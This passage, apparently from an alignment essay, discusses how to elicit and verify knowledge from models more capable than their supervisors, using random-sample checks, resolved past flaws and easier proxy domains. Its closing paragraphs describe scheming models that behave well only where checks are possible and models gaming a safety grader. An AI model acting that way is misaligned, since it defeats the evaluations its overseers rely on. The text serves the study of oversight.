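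However, the result doesn't suggest that unwritten knowledge will be easy to elicit. The more capable student was 10.7 points below its ceiling, compared with 3.0 for the other, so more of its ability was left unelicited. Lao's work on DINO suggests that the photographs also reflected people's choices about what to put in the frame. And AlexNet had learned the categories from human labels, so the categories the students learned also came from those labels. People can't provide good labels for a task they can't judge.

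### A concept without a name

If people lack a concept altogether, the objection holds for any intervention that must target that concept, and the reply that naming is easier than labelling does not answer it.

A student might still learn the concept through general pretraining, as the DINO models learned visual categories, but the designer would have contributed little to that.

Inspecting features could help or harm. In the biography experiment, inspectors removed features they considered irrelevant to a person's profession. An inspector following the same rule on a task that humans cannot judge might well remove the most important feature because it was unfamiliar.

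When people lack the concept a task requires, they could train a model to predict an outcome they can observe, then look for the features it relies on. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave sailors with scurvy different remedies and saw that those who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. He had no concept of a vitamin, but he could tell who had recovered. People would likewise supply a concept such as "recovered", and might find one that explains it among the model's features. This works only if the outcome arrives in time and people can recognise it, which is not true of every risk they would like a model to detect.

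### Checking a model without the answers

After making a concept salient, a designer still needs to know whether the student learned the intended concept. Wen and colleagues suggest that people could write a principle, use ICM to label which of two replies follows it better, and train an assistant on those labels. They add that humans would still have to check that the model interprets the principle as intended, perhaps with help from other models that point out flaws.

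EleutherAI argues that people supervising a more capable model would need a trusted "validation set", because its own results varied so much between tasks and OpenAI's also varied with model size. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence of success on another. The danger of having no such check is clearest in Canavan and colleagues' example of a monitor meant to detect AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice, because no one could test the monitor on those cases.

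The circularity seems to return here, because we can't check whether a model's concept of "safe" matches ours without knowing the safety of at least some programs. A critic could say that naming the concept only postponed the need for the supervisor's knowledge.

Checking a model still requires some knowledge, but far less than labelling every case. If a model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen cases, its error rate is very probably below 1%, whether it has 10,000 other cases to judge or ten million. The checkers need to be right about only those 300 cases, and they can spend much more time on each than they could if they had to label the full set.

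The guarantee covers only the kind of case the checkers sampled. If they can judge only easy cases, they learn little about hard ones. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to chess puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on average across the full range of puzzles, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before finetuning, or slightly worse. A check that used only easy or average puzzles would not have revealed this.

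Easy cases also can't reveal a human simulator, because it answers correctly whenever people do. Cases that people misjudged and later events resolved are more useful. For example, Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014. Suppose that a model tracking safety would flag 80% of programs with such flaws, and one predicting reviewers' opinions would flag 10%. If the model does track safety, each program provides about 2 bits of evidence for that on average, so about ten programs would cancel a 20-bit prior advantage for the hypothesis that it predicts reviewers' opinions.

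These cases have to be new, because a model that has read about Heartbleed can give the right answer by repeating what people now believe. A model that predicts what experts will conclude after an investigation would also pass. It would fail only on flaws that no investigation ever finds, and later events can't test it on those.

Researchers could also run the checks in a field that is as hard as the one that matters but easier to judge. In a post on LessWrong, Ansh argues that such fields probably exist, because what people can evaluate depends partly on where they have put their effort. For example, designing secure cryptography may be as difficult as research on AI safety, but people have worked on it for much longer. Researchers could hide the known answers in cryptography and try to elicit them from the same model they intend to use elsewhere.

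A reader of the post suggested that a student unsure which of several things its supervisor wants could devise test cases that distinguish between them and are simple enough for the supervisor to judge. For example, a student that has learned that flattery wins approval could ask whether flattery really makes an answer better. The supervisor may answer that general question correctly even if flattery sways their ratings. This reduces the supervisor's task to a few well-chosen judgements, but relies on a student that tries to find out what the supervisor wants.

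Ansh warns that a scheming model, one that hides its real aims, could probably tell the checkable field from the field that matters and behave well only in the first. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows its grader may score highly on a safety test because it is aiming for a high score, so the result can't distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend. More correct answers from the checkers would not help here, because the model would answer differently once the checking stopped.
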